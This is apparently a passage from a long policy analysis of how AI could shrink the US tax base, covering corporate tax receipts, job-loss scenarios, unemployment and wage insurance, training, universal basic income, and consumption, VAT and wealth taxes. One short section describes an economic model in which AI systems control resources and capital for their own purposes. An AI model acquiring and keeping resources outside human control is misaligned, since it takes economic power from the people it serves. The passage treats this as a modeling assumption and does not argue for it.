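AI's clearest effect on federal receipts so far is on corporate income tax. This tax brought in $89 billion (23 percent) less in the first ten months of the fiscal year than in the same period a year earlier, according to *Trump’s $200 billion tariff hit swells budget deficit to $2.1 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). CBO attributed the drop to larger deductions for investment. Without them, rising corporate income would have kept receipts from falling.

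AI companies and the 2025 tax law are jointly responsible for the fall in corporate tax payments. Faler (2026) reports in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* that the companies building the largest data centers have taken the most advantage of the law's investment break, though Congress didn't design it for AI. Groz (2026) reports in *The Companies That Got $83 Billion in Tax Breaks Last Year* that companies with ties to data center construction received $83 billion in tax breaks in 2025, nearly half of the total for all companies.

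The data center boom and the new deduction together lowered tax payments more than either would have alone. Under the previous rules, companies could have deducted 40 percent of the cost of new equipment immediately in 2025 and 20 percent in 2026, so the boom would have lowered tax payments even without the new deduction. The deduction would have cost the Treasury less if companies had been investing at their usual pace.

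Some of the lost revenue will come back. Suppose a company buys $100 of chips and pays tax at 21 percent. If the law made it spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $4.20 in tax each year. With an immediate deduction, it saves $21 in the first year and nothing afterward, so the Treasury collects $16.80 less in the first year and $4.20 more in each of the next four. While companies keep increasing their spending on chips, new deductions outweigh these later payments, and revenue stays low. If spending levels off, corporate tax revenue should recover, provided the companies are still profitable.

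The figures are consistent with a one-time drop. Corporate receipts were already $88 billion behind the previous year by the end of May, and the gap had hardly changed by the end of July. The law passed in July 2025, so later comparisons are increasingly with months when companies were already using the new deductions. CBO also seems to have expected most of the decline, because all revenue other than tariffs and income and payroll taxes was only $25 billion below its February projection.

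Profits are nevertheless taxed lightly for now. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that favors higher corporate taxes, studied 706 large companies with $1.88 trillion in US profits in 2025. They paid 10.4 percent of those profits in federal income tax, the lowest rate ITEP has found in more than 40 years, according to its report *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts, Corporate America Paid Less*. At the official 21 percent rate, they would have paid about $200 billion more. Dynan and colleagues assume that existing assets and very high profits bear the full 21 percent before shareholders pay any tax, so their estimate for this kind of income looks too high for current conditions.

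### The threat that is already here

In an August 2026 Brookings article, *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel argue that lawmakers worry most about widespread job losses, which are uncertain, and rarely mention the federal debt, which is rising with or without AI. Growing interest payments leave less money for everything else, including help for workers if AI displaces them. They also argue that capital income is already taxed too lightly, and that taxing it more effectively would help with both problems.

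The budget data support the paper's point about interest. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimates that net interest reached about $1.1 trillion in fiscal 2026, a record 3.4 percent of GDP. That was more than the government spent on defense or on Medicare. Interest cost $125 billion more than the year before, an increase equal to about three-quarters of the growth in total receipts and larger than the decline in corporate tax.

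Gordon and Patel inaccurately describe the study as finding that debt falls most when workers lose their jobs to AI and the savings go to top earners. The improvement is just as large in scenario 2, in which nobody loses a job. Their broader point about capital still follows from scenario 4, where debt would end up below its current share of GDP if the gains were taxed at the top quintile's average rate.

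### Signs that AI is eroding the tax base

A fall in total tax receipts would be poor evidence that AI is reducing tax revenue, because tariffs, refunds and delayed deadlines can also cause one. Several narrower developments would be harder to explain without AI.

| Data | Sign of erosion | Other causes to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld income and payroll taxes | Growth well below GDP growth for several years, or a fall in dollars | Tax cuts for workers, a recession |
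| Labor's share after depreciation and production taxes | A lasting fall well below 70 percent | A short surge in profits |
| Jobs and pay by occupation | Declines where companies use AI most, compared with similar occupations | A general slowdown in hiring |
| Taxes on companies and investors | Little recovery after the write-offs run out, despite high profits | New tax breaks, a fall in share prices |
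| Prices | Falling prices in industries that replace staff with AI | Cheaper materials or imports |

The first and fourth signs would have to appear together. If withheld taxes lagged but companies and their shareholders paid enough extra tax to make up the difference, the tax base would be changing rather than shrinking. Falling prices would point to the outcome Price and Suresh describe, in which companies pass the saved wages on to customers.

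Erosion could also be too slow to notice in any one year. If GDP grew by 5.5 percent a year in dollars and withheld taxes by 4 percent, as they did in 2026, these taxes would be 13 percent smaller relative to GDP after ten years. By then the government would be losing about 1.5 percent of GDP a year, even though withheld taxes had risen in dollars every year.

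## What would job losses cost, and how could governments support workers?

In scenario 3, AI makes one occupation after another obsolete over several decades. Call-center workers might lose their jobs first, followed by some kinds of lawyers. New jobs appear, but many of the people who lost work lack the skills for them. Dynan and colleagues assume that within ten years this raises the unemployment rate and lowers the labor force participation rate by 1 percentage point each, leaving about 3 million more people without work at any given time.

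That number looks too low given the study's own assumptions. The study adds a 1-point rise in unemployment to a 1-point fall in labor force participation, then applies the sum to a labor force of about 170 million. But the participation rate is a share of all adults, about 275 million people, so a 1-point fall takes about 2.7 million people out of the labor force. Adding the 1.7 million unemployed brings the total to roughly 4.4 million. The same correction raises the number in scenario 4 from about 10 million to about 14 million. Cost estimates based on the study's figures are therefore likely to be low.

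### A larger shock than Chinese imports

Dynan and colleagues compare scenario 3, in which AI leaves 3 million people out of work at a given moment, with the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that eliminated about 1.5 million to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. The AI shock is larger than these figures suggest, because the China shock figure is a total over seven years. If people displaced by AI spent an average of three years without work, about 1 million would have to lose their jobs every year to keep the number out of work at 3 million.

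The losses would also be less geographically concentrated than those from Chinese imports, which hit particular factory towns. Layoffs there reduced local tax revenue and business confidence, which led to further decline. AI would affect the same occupations in many places at once, so this kind of regional spiral is less likely. But a laid-off legal assistant in a prosperous city would still have to find work that fits their skills. Dynan told Harvard Griffin GSAS that she knew of no earlier technology that had threatened highly educated workers in the way AI might.

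In scenario 4, the unemployment rate rises by 2 percentage points and labor force participation falls by 4, gradually over 30 years. The losses are permanent because employers need fewer people. A training course can prepare someone for a vacancy that would otherwise stay open in scenario 3, but in scenario 4 it may only help that person get a job ahead of someone else.

### The cost missing from the debt projections

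The debt figure for scenario 3 assumes that other workers make up for all the lost work, and it includes no extra benefits for people without jobs. Rough calculations from outside the study show how much these two points affect the figure.

Paying each of the 3 million people $30,000 a year, half of a former salary of $60,000, would cost $90 billion a year, a little under 0.3 percent of GDP. If nobody made up for the lost work, the government would also lose the tax on it. In the earlier example of a $100 economy, 2 percent of wages is $1.20, and the tax on that is 29 cents, or another 0.3 percent of income.

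Because the job losses build up during the first decade, each of these two costs would add about 7 points of GDP to the debt over 30 years. Together they would cancel more than a quarter of the 49-point improvement in scenario 3. This estimate excludes health coverage and the effect of a smaller GDP on the debt ratio.

In scenario 4, the same payment to 10 million people would eventually cost $300 billion a year, or about 0.9 percent of today's GDP. Many people would also lose their employer health insurance, which Dynan and colleagues expect to increase pressure for public coverage. People who spent years without work would receive smaller Social Security pensions unless Congress changed the benefit formula.

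### What happens to people who lose their jobs

Losing a job can reduce a worker's earnings long after they find another. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) used Pennsylvania payroll records to follow workers who had been with the same employer for at least six years. They compared those who left firms that were shedding large numbers of staff with similar workers who stayed employed. Over the long term, the annual earnings losses of those who left averaged 25 percent. Someone who had earned $60,000 would lose $15,000 a year. At the labor tax rate from the $100 example, the federal government would lose about $3,600 a year in tax.

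These were long-serving workers in a state with declining heavy industry, so their losses were probably larger than average. Couch and Placzek (2010) did a similar study in Connecticut and found losses of up to about 15 percent after six years. Braxton and Taska, cited by Dynan and colleagues, attributed nearly half of the average fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. People who can't do the new jobs in their own occupation often move to a worse-paid one.

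Job loss can also shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched Pennsylvania employment records from the 1970s and 1980s to Social Security death records. Among men who had held their jobs for a long time, death rates in the year after a job loss were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. The effect faded, but the annual risk of death was still 10 to 15 percent higher after 20 years. If that increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. The effects may be smaller in other countries. In Austria, Kuhn, Lalive and Zweimüller found that plant closures raised spending on antidepressants and on men's hospital stays for mental health problems, but total health spending hardly changed.

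The replacement of telephone operators is a close historical parallel to AI, because a machine took over almost the whole job. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US telephone network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared cities that switched at different times and traced individual operators through census records. Young women who entered the labor market after the switch were no less likely to work, because clerical and service jobs replaced the lost ones. But ten years later, the existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working.

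Autor and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in places exposed to Chinese imports. They used records that link workers to employers and showed that total employment there eventually recovered fully. Almost all of the recovery came from people who were new to the local labor market, including young adults and immigrants in their first US jobs. Very few former factory workers moved into the growing industries.

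This evidence weakens ITIF's argument about new occupations. Those occupations did appear, but they went mostly to people other than the workers who had lost their jobs. A government's tax base could therefore recover while the government still owed those workers decades of support.

AI may affect different workers. Manning and Aguirre (2026), also cited in the study, estimated how easily people in each occupation could move to other work. They found that the workers most exposed to AI could, on average, move more easily than others, but that millions of exposed workers would still struggle, many of them in clerical and administrative jobs.

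### What support would cost

Dynan and colleagues describe a range of responses but estimate the cost of only one, a universal basic income. The other amounts in the table below are illustrations for scenario 3. The training figure is based on 2021 funding for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. According to The Center Square, Congress gave the program $633.6 million that year and it served 107,454 people, or about $5,900 each.

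| Response | Who receives it | Amount per person per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | 2 million people in new, lower-paid jobs | $7,500 | $15 billion |
| Training and job placement | 3 million people without work | $5,900 | $18 billion |
| Unemployment benefits | 3 million people without work | $30,000 | $90 billion |
| Public jobs | 3 million people without work | $45,000 in pay and running costs | $135 billion |
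| Universal basic income | Everyone in the country | $15,000 | More than $5 trillion |

The table gives gross costs, which don't subtract the value of the work done in public jobs or the extra tax people later pay if their training succeeds. Even so, it shows that most help for displaced workers would cost a fraction of 1 percent of GDP, while a universal payment would cost about 16 percent.

### Unemployment insurance

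Unemployment insurance pays most laid-off workers about half of their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, though the details vary by state. In *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, published in The Argument, Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab recommended building on existing programs. Congress could expand unemployment insurance faster than it could create a new program, and workers don't have to prove that AI caused their layoff to collect benefits.

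Unemployment insurance misses many people who need it. Almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people did not apply for benefits in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Some were confused about the rules, and others gave up on a complicated application. Freelancers and gig workers usually don't qualify. Covering them is difficult because it is hard to define when a person with irregular work is unemployed.

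Twenty-six weeks is also a short time to learn a new occupation. But longer benefits can slow people's return to work. Marinescu and Skandalis (2021) found that unemployed people search harder and accept lower pay when their benefits are about to run out. This delay does less harm when jobs are scarce, because one person who searches harder may just take a job another applicant would have filled. Landais, Michaillat and Saez (2018) concluded that benefits should replace more of the lost wage at such times.

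Critics on the right put more weight on the incentives. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm argue that earlier transition programs did little for workers and that a larger safety net could leave millions idle. The evidence on job search partly supports this concern, but the earnings research suggests that many displaced workers would have serious difficulties even if they searched hard.

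Democrats have proposed a large expansion of unemployment benefits. On October 23, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon announced a set of bills in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). One of them, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by 2028, set minimum benefit levels, and make the federal government pay the full cost of extended benefits.

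The bill would double the length of benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment rose sharply, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that the threshold is an unemployment rate of 8.5 percent. Unemployment would stay well below that in both of the study's job-loss scenarios, rising from the recent rate of about 4.4 percent to 5.4 percent in scenario 3 and 6.4 percent in scenario 4. People who stop looking for work would not count toward the threshold, although they make up more than half of the job losses in both scenarios.

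Other parts of the bill fit these scenarios better. A "transition wage" would support people for up to 26 additional weeks while they retrain after losing a job to technological change. A "jobseeker's allowance" would help people outside the regular system, such as gig workers. Blake also cites a Roll Call report that income support during retraining could last up to two years.

Blake thinks the bill has little chance in a committee that Republicans control. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, Wyden will have to reintroduce it.

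Outside Congress, Third Way, a center-left policy institute in Washington, also calls for a national minimum benefit in its *AI Disruption Plan*, with extensions that start automatically in a downturn. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes instead that labor unions run jobless benefits and retraining. Unions could help people apply and would gain contact with potential members, but they would have to build this capacity while their membership is at a historic low.

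### Wage insurance

Unemployment benefits stop when a person finds work, even if the new job pays much less. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), workers aged 50 and over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 job would have received $5,000 a year. Workers who lost their jobs after June 30, 2022 can't receive TAA benefits, because Congress let the program's authorization lapse.

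The payment encourages people to take a job soon, since they receive nothing until they start work, but it also weakens the incentive to look for a better-paid one. If the person in the example found a job at $42,000 instead, the insurance payment would fall from $5,000 to $4,000, offsetting half of the extra $2,000 in wages. This is equivalent to a 50 percent tax on the higher pay while the insurance lasts, in addition to ordinary taxes.

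Wage insurance doesn't seem to have caused a serious rush into poor jobs. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) found that eligibility for wage insurance under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) substantially increased employment and earnings in the short run. An earlier study by Hyman and others found that eligible workers were more likely to have a job afterward and that their long-run earnings were not noticeably different. Both studies looked at older workers who had lost jobs to trade, so the results may not apply to a 28-year-old programmer with more to gain from a long search or a new qualification.

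Whether the program is fair is harder to settle, because two people could do the same job for the same $40,000 and only the one who used to earn more would get a payment. Advocates can answer that car insurance also pays only people who have lost something. This argument is stronger if workers fund the program through their own contributions.

Robert Litan, an economist at Brookings, has worked on wage insurance for more than 20 years. *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan, 2005) proposed replacing half of lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year for two years. The estimated cost was about $3.5 billion a year, or roughly $6 billion in today's prices. *Wage insurance* (Litan, 2016) presented the payments as a subsidy for on-the-job training, since people would learn new skills while working. Litan expected the program to cost several billion dollars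 a year, and several times more in a severe recession.

Litan (2026) extends this work to AI in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which sets out the details and cost of a new insurance plan for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The table's $15 billion for wage insurance is about two and a half times the inflation-adjusted cost of the 2005 proposal. The estimate is based on 1 million people a year taking jobs that pay $15,000 less than their old ones. Litan's warning about recessions suggests that a sudden wave of layoffs could cost several times as much.

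### Training and job placement

Elmendorf told The Center Square that he would put worker training and job placement first. He said the country had needed both for decades and could do more about them regardless of AI's effects. He wanted to revive TAA and open it to people who had lost their jobs for any reason.

TAA's history supports the case for open eligibility. The program required proof that trade had caused a layoff, and it failed to reach many of the workers Congress had intended to help, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Proving that AI caused a layoff would be even harder. If an insurance company introduces AI software, loses a large client and closes an office in the same year, nobody can say which of these events caused a particular clerk's layoff. Elmendorf considers such inquiries "generally not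 very successful, and also not very relevant".

Wyden's transition wage could run into this difficulty, because it is meant for people displaced by technological change. A bipartisan bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make companies report layoffs related to AI. In July, The Center Square reported that the bill had been stuck in committee since November 2025. Elmendorf generally favors collecting more data but doubts that companies can separate AI from other causes of layoffs.

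Opening the program to everyone would cost more, because workers lose jobs all the time in a healthy economy and most find new ones without help. Dynan and colleagues suggest a compromise that would cover job losses with structural causes but exclude ordinary turnover. Evidence of a structural cause could be a mass layoff, shrinking employment in the person's occupation or a large drop in pay at the next job.

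Training has a mixed record. The United States spends less than one-fifth as much on training and employment services, relative to GDP, as the average advanced economy. Low spending may reflect doubts about whether the programs work. Katz and colleagues (2022) found few cases of large, lasting earnings gains from government-sponsored programs in general, but did find such gains from programs that prepare people for particular industries with strong local demand. The industry-specific programs screen applicants, teach occupational and social skills, and help with practical problems.

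These results are harder to apply to everyone because the programs accept the applicants most likely to succeed. The same training may work less well for a 58-year-old administrator who doesn't want to become a nurse. In an Italian study that Dynan and colleagues cite, retraining worked better when it matched people to occupations that fit how they saw themselves.

New skills can also become obsolete. Hyman (2022) estimated that TAA's training and other support raised wages and employment over the following decade, but the effect on annual earnings had faded by the end. If AI keeps changing the work employers need, the benefit might fade sooner. Dynan and colleagues therefore favor short, repeatable courses.

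Young workers may need a different kind of help. Junior staff learn by doing simpler tasks, and employers accept their inexperience because those tasks are useful. If AI does the simple tasks, a company has less reason to train a beginner who may later leave for a competitor. The study suggests that the government could subsidize this training or coordinate it among employers.

### Creating jobs

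Training can't make up for a permanent shortage of jobs, so in scenario 4 the government would need other measures. It could make hiring cheaper by abolishing payroll taxes, but those taxes supply about a third of federal revenue. Abolishing them would also weaken the idea that workers earn their Social Security and Medicare benefits through their own contributions, an idea that helps protect both programs politically.

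The government could also hire people itself. In the 1930s, when US unemployment stayed above 14 percent for a decade, the Works Progress Administration employed about 3 million people at its peak. That was 6 percent of a labor force of about 50 million, the same proportion that loses work in scenario 4. Dynan and colleagues give the same figure for the Civilian Conservation Corps, but 3 million people served in the corps over its whole existence, and it never had many more than 500,000 members at once.

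Many people in the public jobs programs of the 1930s built roads, parks and public buildings. Construction now needs more skilled workers and expensive equipment, so it would employ fewer people. Dynan and colleagues think caring for children and older people is a better fit. Some care jobs require little training or equipment. Many families will also want more care than they can afford, so public jobs would add to private care instead of replacing it. AI-controlled machines may take over some of this work too, but the authors expect people to keep wanting human carers.

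Two recent proposals would start on a smaller scale. The Ready to Work Act, which Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland introduced in September 2026, would fund temporary paid jobs for the roughly 2 million long-term unemployed Americans (Brown, 2026, *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*). The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) suggests letting people choose a public job instead of unemployment benefits, beginning with an expansion of AmeriCorps, the national service program.

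Public jobs have some advantages over cash. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that the study cites, 67 percent thought a future in which robots did most jobs would be mostly bad because people need work for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should get an income in that future, 39 percent preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31 percent a universal payment. In an experiment in a refugee camp, paid work improved people's psychological well-being more than comparable cash support did, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue temporarily without pay. Camp residents have few other ways to spend their time, so the effect might be weaker elsewhere.

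### Earlier retirement and shorter hours

If there were permanently too few jobs, workers could make room for others by retiring earlier or working fewer hours. Congress could encourage earlier retirement by lowering the age for full Social Security benefits, which has risen from 65 to 67, or the Medicare eligibility age, which is 65. One aim of Social Security in the 1930s was to persuade older workers to leave jobs that younger people could take.

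Economists usually reject this reasoning, because the number of jobs isn't fixed. Workers also spend money, which creates work for others. The argument makes sense only if demand for labor stays weak for years, as it does in scenario 4. A policy based on it would be a poor response to scenario 3, in which employers still have vacancies but can't find people with the right skills.

Even in scenario 4, an electrician's retirement does not open a job for a displaced accountant. The policy would also be expensive. Judging by the study's figures, the average Social Security retirement benefit is more than $22,500 a year, so each additional million retirees would cost more than $22 billion a year in pensions alone, and they would stop paying payroll tax.

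Retirement could still improve life for some older people without work. In Germany, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with life when they retired, while people who retired from a job felt about the same. The researchers' explanation was that retired people are not expected to work, so those who had been unemployed no longer felt they were failing to meet a social norm.

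### Broader benefits and free services

AI could leave many households behind even if no one in them loses a job, as in scenario 2. Governments could respond by extending benefits for people with low incomes, such as housing assistance and health insurance subsidies. They could also offer everyone free or cheap services, such as preschool, job training, public transport or care for older people.

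Benefits for low-income households cost less than free services for everyone because they go only to people who need them. But they shrink as a family earns more, which reduces the reward for working, and some people don't apply because they feel ashamed. Free services for everyone avoid both problems and may win wider support from voters, but much of the money would go to families who could have paid for the services themselves.

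People also disagree about whether the government should do more when inequality grows. Some think the existing system does enough because it automatically takes more tax from people who get richer. Others would increase redistribution because an extra dollar matters more to a poor family, or because very large fortunes bring political power. Congress has expanded public health coverage and tax credits for low-income families, but its tax cuts of 2017 and 2025 and its benefit cuts of 2025 increased inequality.

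Health insurance may be the most urgent gap for people who lose their jobs. Edwards calls it the main obstacle to any program for the long-term unemployed. Federal law lets many laid-off workers keep their former employer's plan, but they must pay the employer's share of the cost as well as their own when their wages have stopped. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* recommends portable health benefits, which people would keep when they changed or lost jobs. These benefits would help people who retrain, retire early or start a business, whatever other support they received.

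### Universal basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) would give everyone a regular cash payment whether or not they worked. Workers who lost a job would not have to prove why, and nobody would miss out because of a complicated application. It would also reach people who still had jobs but whose pay had stagnated because of AI.

The main objection is that payments of $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion annually. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest, and almost all of the $5.40 trillion the Treasury collected in fiscal 2026. If the payment rose only with prices, the extra tax revenue from growth in scenario 4 would cover roughly half the cost by 2056, leaving nothing to reduce the debt.

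Some advocates would pay for a UBI by abolishing existing benefits. Hoynes and Rothstein (2019) found that this would move money away from the people who depend on those benefits most. A much larger share would go to adults without children or disabilities, and more would go to middle-income households than to poor ones. Replacing an average Social Security pension with a $15,000 UBI would cut a retiree's benefit by more than a third. Protecting current recipients would mean paying for much of the old system as well as the new one. A smaller payment, or one that shrank as income rose, would cost less but would no longer give everyone enough to live on.

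Another objection is that people would work less. Studies of other unconditional payments, including Alaska's annual dividend from its oil fund, have found modest to moderate effects on work. Kearney and Mogstad (2019) doubt that these results apply to a full UBI, because most of the payments were small or made long ago. In scenario 3, employers would still need workers, and anyone who stopped working would reduce the tax revenue that paid for the program. This would matter less in scenario 4, where there would be too few jobs for everyone who wanted one, so a person who chose to stay home would leave a job for someone else.

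## How could governments tax or own a share of the gains?

A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages needs another source if AI moves income to owners of capital. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood worked out which taxes would still raise money in an economy where machines can do virtually all paid work, including physical work. They don't treat such an economy as certain, since people may still want other people to provide some goods and services. Brookings discloses that Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council and that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

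### The limit on labor taxes

A tax on wages can never bring in more than the total wage bill, and people work less as the rate rises. Korinek and Lockwood combine these two limits in a formula for the most that labor taxes can raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = labor share ÷ (1 + ε × labor share)

ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a 10 percent rise in take-home pay leads people to work about 5 percent more. The maximum occurs at a tax rate of 1 ÷ (1 + ε × labor share). The table applies both formulas with ε at 0.5, a value chosen for illustration.

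| Labor share of output (percent) | Tax rate that raises the most (percent) | Maximum revenue (percent of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 77 | 46 |
| 40 | 83 | 33 |
| 20 | 91 | 18 |
| 5 | 98 | 5 |

As capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, the most revenue a wage tax can raise approaches zero, even though the tax rate needed to raise it climbs toward 100 percent. Any real government would stop far below these ceilings. Federal spending is currently about 23 percent of GDP, so if labor's share were 20 percent, no wage tax could pay for all of it.

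The formula describes revenue relative to output, so labor taxes could still raise as much in dollars if output grew enough. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge this but think greater inequality would give governments a reason to look for other revenue.

### From wages to spending

While people still do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumer spending. They prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. Suppose the tax adds 25 percent to the price of everything. Someone who spends $100 gets $80 worth of goods and pays $20 in tax, whether the money came from a salary, a dividend or old savings. If wages dwindled, the tax would still collect revenue when people spent their dividends and savings.

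A consumption tax also leaves the reward for saving unchanged. Suppose $100 grows at 5 percent a year for 30 years, to $432. A tax of 20 percent of all spending takes the same fraction whether people spend the money now or later. A 20 percent tax on each year's return takes nothing from someone who spends the $100 immediately, but leaves someone who waits 30 years with $324, 25 percent less than without the tax.

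US taxes at all levels of government come to about a quarter of GDP, and Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing them would take a consumption tax of 37.5 percent. A rate that high would give people more reason to evade the tax, or to avoid it by doing things for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. If these problems kept the rate too low, Korinek and Lockwood would also tax the normal return to capital, even though that would discourage saving.

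### When AI systems keep what they produce

Consumption taxes would fail if most output never reached a human consumer. This could happen if a few people owned the AI industry and, with little left to buy, reinvested nearly everything. It could also happen if AI systems controlled resources themselves and used them to build more infrastructure or pursue other goals.

In Korinek and Lockwood's model of this stage, an AI entity owns all the capital. The entity spends some of it on its own purposes and reinvests the rest. The government cannot tax that spending, but it taxes the remaining capital, and people live on the proceeds. A high tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow, so the problem resembles deciding how much of a growing forest to cut each year.

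In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax rate on the whole stock of capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 percent a year. If the capital earned 20 percent a year, the tax would take about a quarter of that return. With a different standard assumption about how willing people are to postpone consumption, the best rate rises to about 11 percent, which would take more than 60 percent of the return. The 4 percent figure is therefore a weak guide to an actual tax rate. The model also assumes that the government could still collect taxes from an entity that owned everything.

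### Taxing profits without discouraging investment

In either stage, Korinek and Lockwood would heavily tax supernormal returns, meaning returns above the normal level a company needs to justify an investment. Suppose that level is 7 percent. If a project earns exactly 7 percent, a 20 percent tax on the return leaves 5.6 percent, so the company abandons the project. But if the government took half of the 43 points above the normal return on a project that earns 50 percent, the company would keep 28.5 percent and still go ahead.

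Supernormal returns are hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose investors put $100 into each of ten AI startups. Nine fail, and the tenth returns $1,070. The investors have made 7 percent on their $1,000, a normal return, but the successful startup appears enormously profitable. If the government took half of that startup's return above 7 percent and gave nothing back for the failures, the investors would lose about 40 percent of their money. A tax on supernormal returns therefore needs to compensate investors for losses as well as tax their gains, which governments find hard to do.

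Some supernormal returns are easier to identify because they come from things nobody can produce more of, such as land, radio spectrum and satellite orbits. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that certain unique datasets might also qualify. But if a government mistakenly included something that companies can produce, a heavy tax on it would reduce its supply.

### Higher taxes on profits and capital gains

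Congress could collect more from capital through existing taxes. It could raise the 21 percent corporate rate, tax capital gains like wages, and end stepped-up basis, which lets gains escape income tax when the owner dies. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, an ITEP brief by Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), also describes Senator Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act, which would tax the richest people's gains on traded shares every year. Owners of assets that are hard to value could wait to pay the tax until they sold, but they would pay extra to cancel the benefit of waiting.

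The Harvard and Brookings study does not estimate how much such changes would raise, but its method allows a rough calculation for scenario 4, in which capital income is taxed at 15 percent. The table assumes that companies invest as much as before, that the tax rate on normal returns stays the same, and that the same fraction of the tax is lost to evasion.

| Change in the law | Tax rate on the extra income (percent) | Further reduction in 2056 debt (points of GDP) |
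|---|---|---|
| Raise the corporate rate from 21 to 28 percent | 17.6 | 10 |
| Tax shareholders' gains every year at 23.8 percent | 19.7 | 19 |
| Both | 21.8 | 28 |

Ending stepped-up basis alone would achieve only part of the improvement in the second row, because owners could still put off the tax until they died. Raising the corporate rate would have a smaller immediate effect, bringing in roughly $17 billion a year per percentage point at current receipts.

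The main objection to higher taxes on capital is that they reduce saving, investment and growth, especially if companies can move abroad. This objection applies less to the corporate tax than to other taxes on capital. Companies can immediately deduct much of the cost of their equipment, so a higher rate would fall mostly on profits above a normal return on investment.

A more practical weakness is that the tax misses companies without profits. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Their shareholders can still become very rich as the companies rise in value, and owe no tax on those gains until they sell.

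### Wealth taxes

A wealth tax would reach those shareholders sooner, because it applies to what people own rather than what they earn. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman backed a proposal in California to take 5 percent of billionaires' wealth over five years. Someone with $10 billion would pay $100 million a year. Saez and Zucman, with a coauthor, estimated that California's billionaires recently paid about 0.2 percent of their wealth in individual income tax each year, which would be $20 million on the same fortune. They expected a permanent tax to raise substantial revenue even after some billionaires left the state.

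It is unclear whether the Constitution allows a federal wealth tax. Officials would also have to value private companies every year, and an AI startup's value can change severalfold between funding rounds. The legal scholar Zachary Liscow prefers higher income and corporate tax rates and an end to stepped-up basis, partly because they avoid both problems. Liscow estimates that existing taxes reach about 60 percent of the richest 0.1 percent's economic income, which includes gains on assets they haven't sold.

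An annual wealth tax also takes a larger share of low returns than of high ones, which is the wrong way around by Korinek and Lockwood's standard. A 1 percent tax takes a fifth of the return on an asset that earns 5 percent, but only a fiftieth of the return on one that earns 50 percent. A one-time tax that nobody expected would avoid this problem, since it couldn't change past investment decisions. But investors might reasonably expect the government to impose another one.

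### A value-added tax

The usual broad consumption tax is a value-added tax (VAT), which businesses collect at each stage of production. Suppose the rate is 10 percent. A chipmaker sells $100 of chips to an AI company and adds $10 in tax, which it sends to the government. The AI company sells $300 of services to a tutoring firm and adds $30 in tax, but it subtracts the $10 it paid and sends the government $20. The tutoring firm charges families $500 plus $50 in tax, subtracts the $30 it paid and sends the government $20. The government has collected $50, which is 10 percent of what the families bought, and no business has borne any tax on its chips or software.

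According to Muresianu, the United States is the only developed country without a VAT. Consumption is about two-thirds of US income, so a 10 percent VAT on all consumption would raise more than $2 trillion a year. Governments usually exempt many goods and services, but even if they exempted half of consumption, the tax would raise about $1.1 trillion, or 3.3 percent of GDP, which is more than this year's primary deficit.

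The strongest objection to a consumption tax is that it would take a larger share of income from poorer households, which spend nearly everything they earn, than from rich ones, which save a lot. The government could exempt a basic amount of spending or return some of the revenue as equal payments to everyone, but it would then have to charge a higher rate or accept less revenue. Retired people would also pay tax when they spent savings on which they had already paid income tax.

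Rich owners of AI shares could postpone a VAT by not spending, but they would gain less from waiting than they do under the capital gains tax. In the earlier saving example, a 20 percent tax on $432 in 30 years is worth $20 today at a 5 percent interest rate, the same as a 20 percent tax on the $100 now. A consumption tax would be useful to a government that acts late, because it could still collect a share of extraordinary AI profits that owners had already made but not yet spent.

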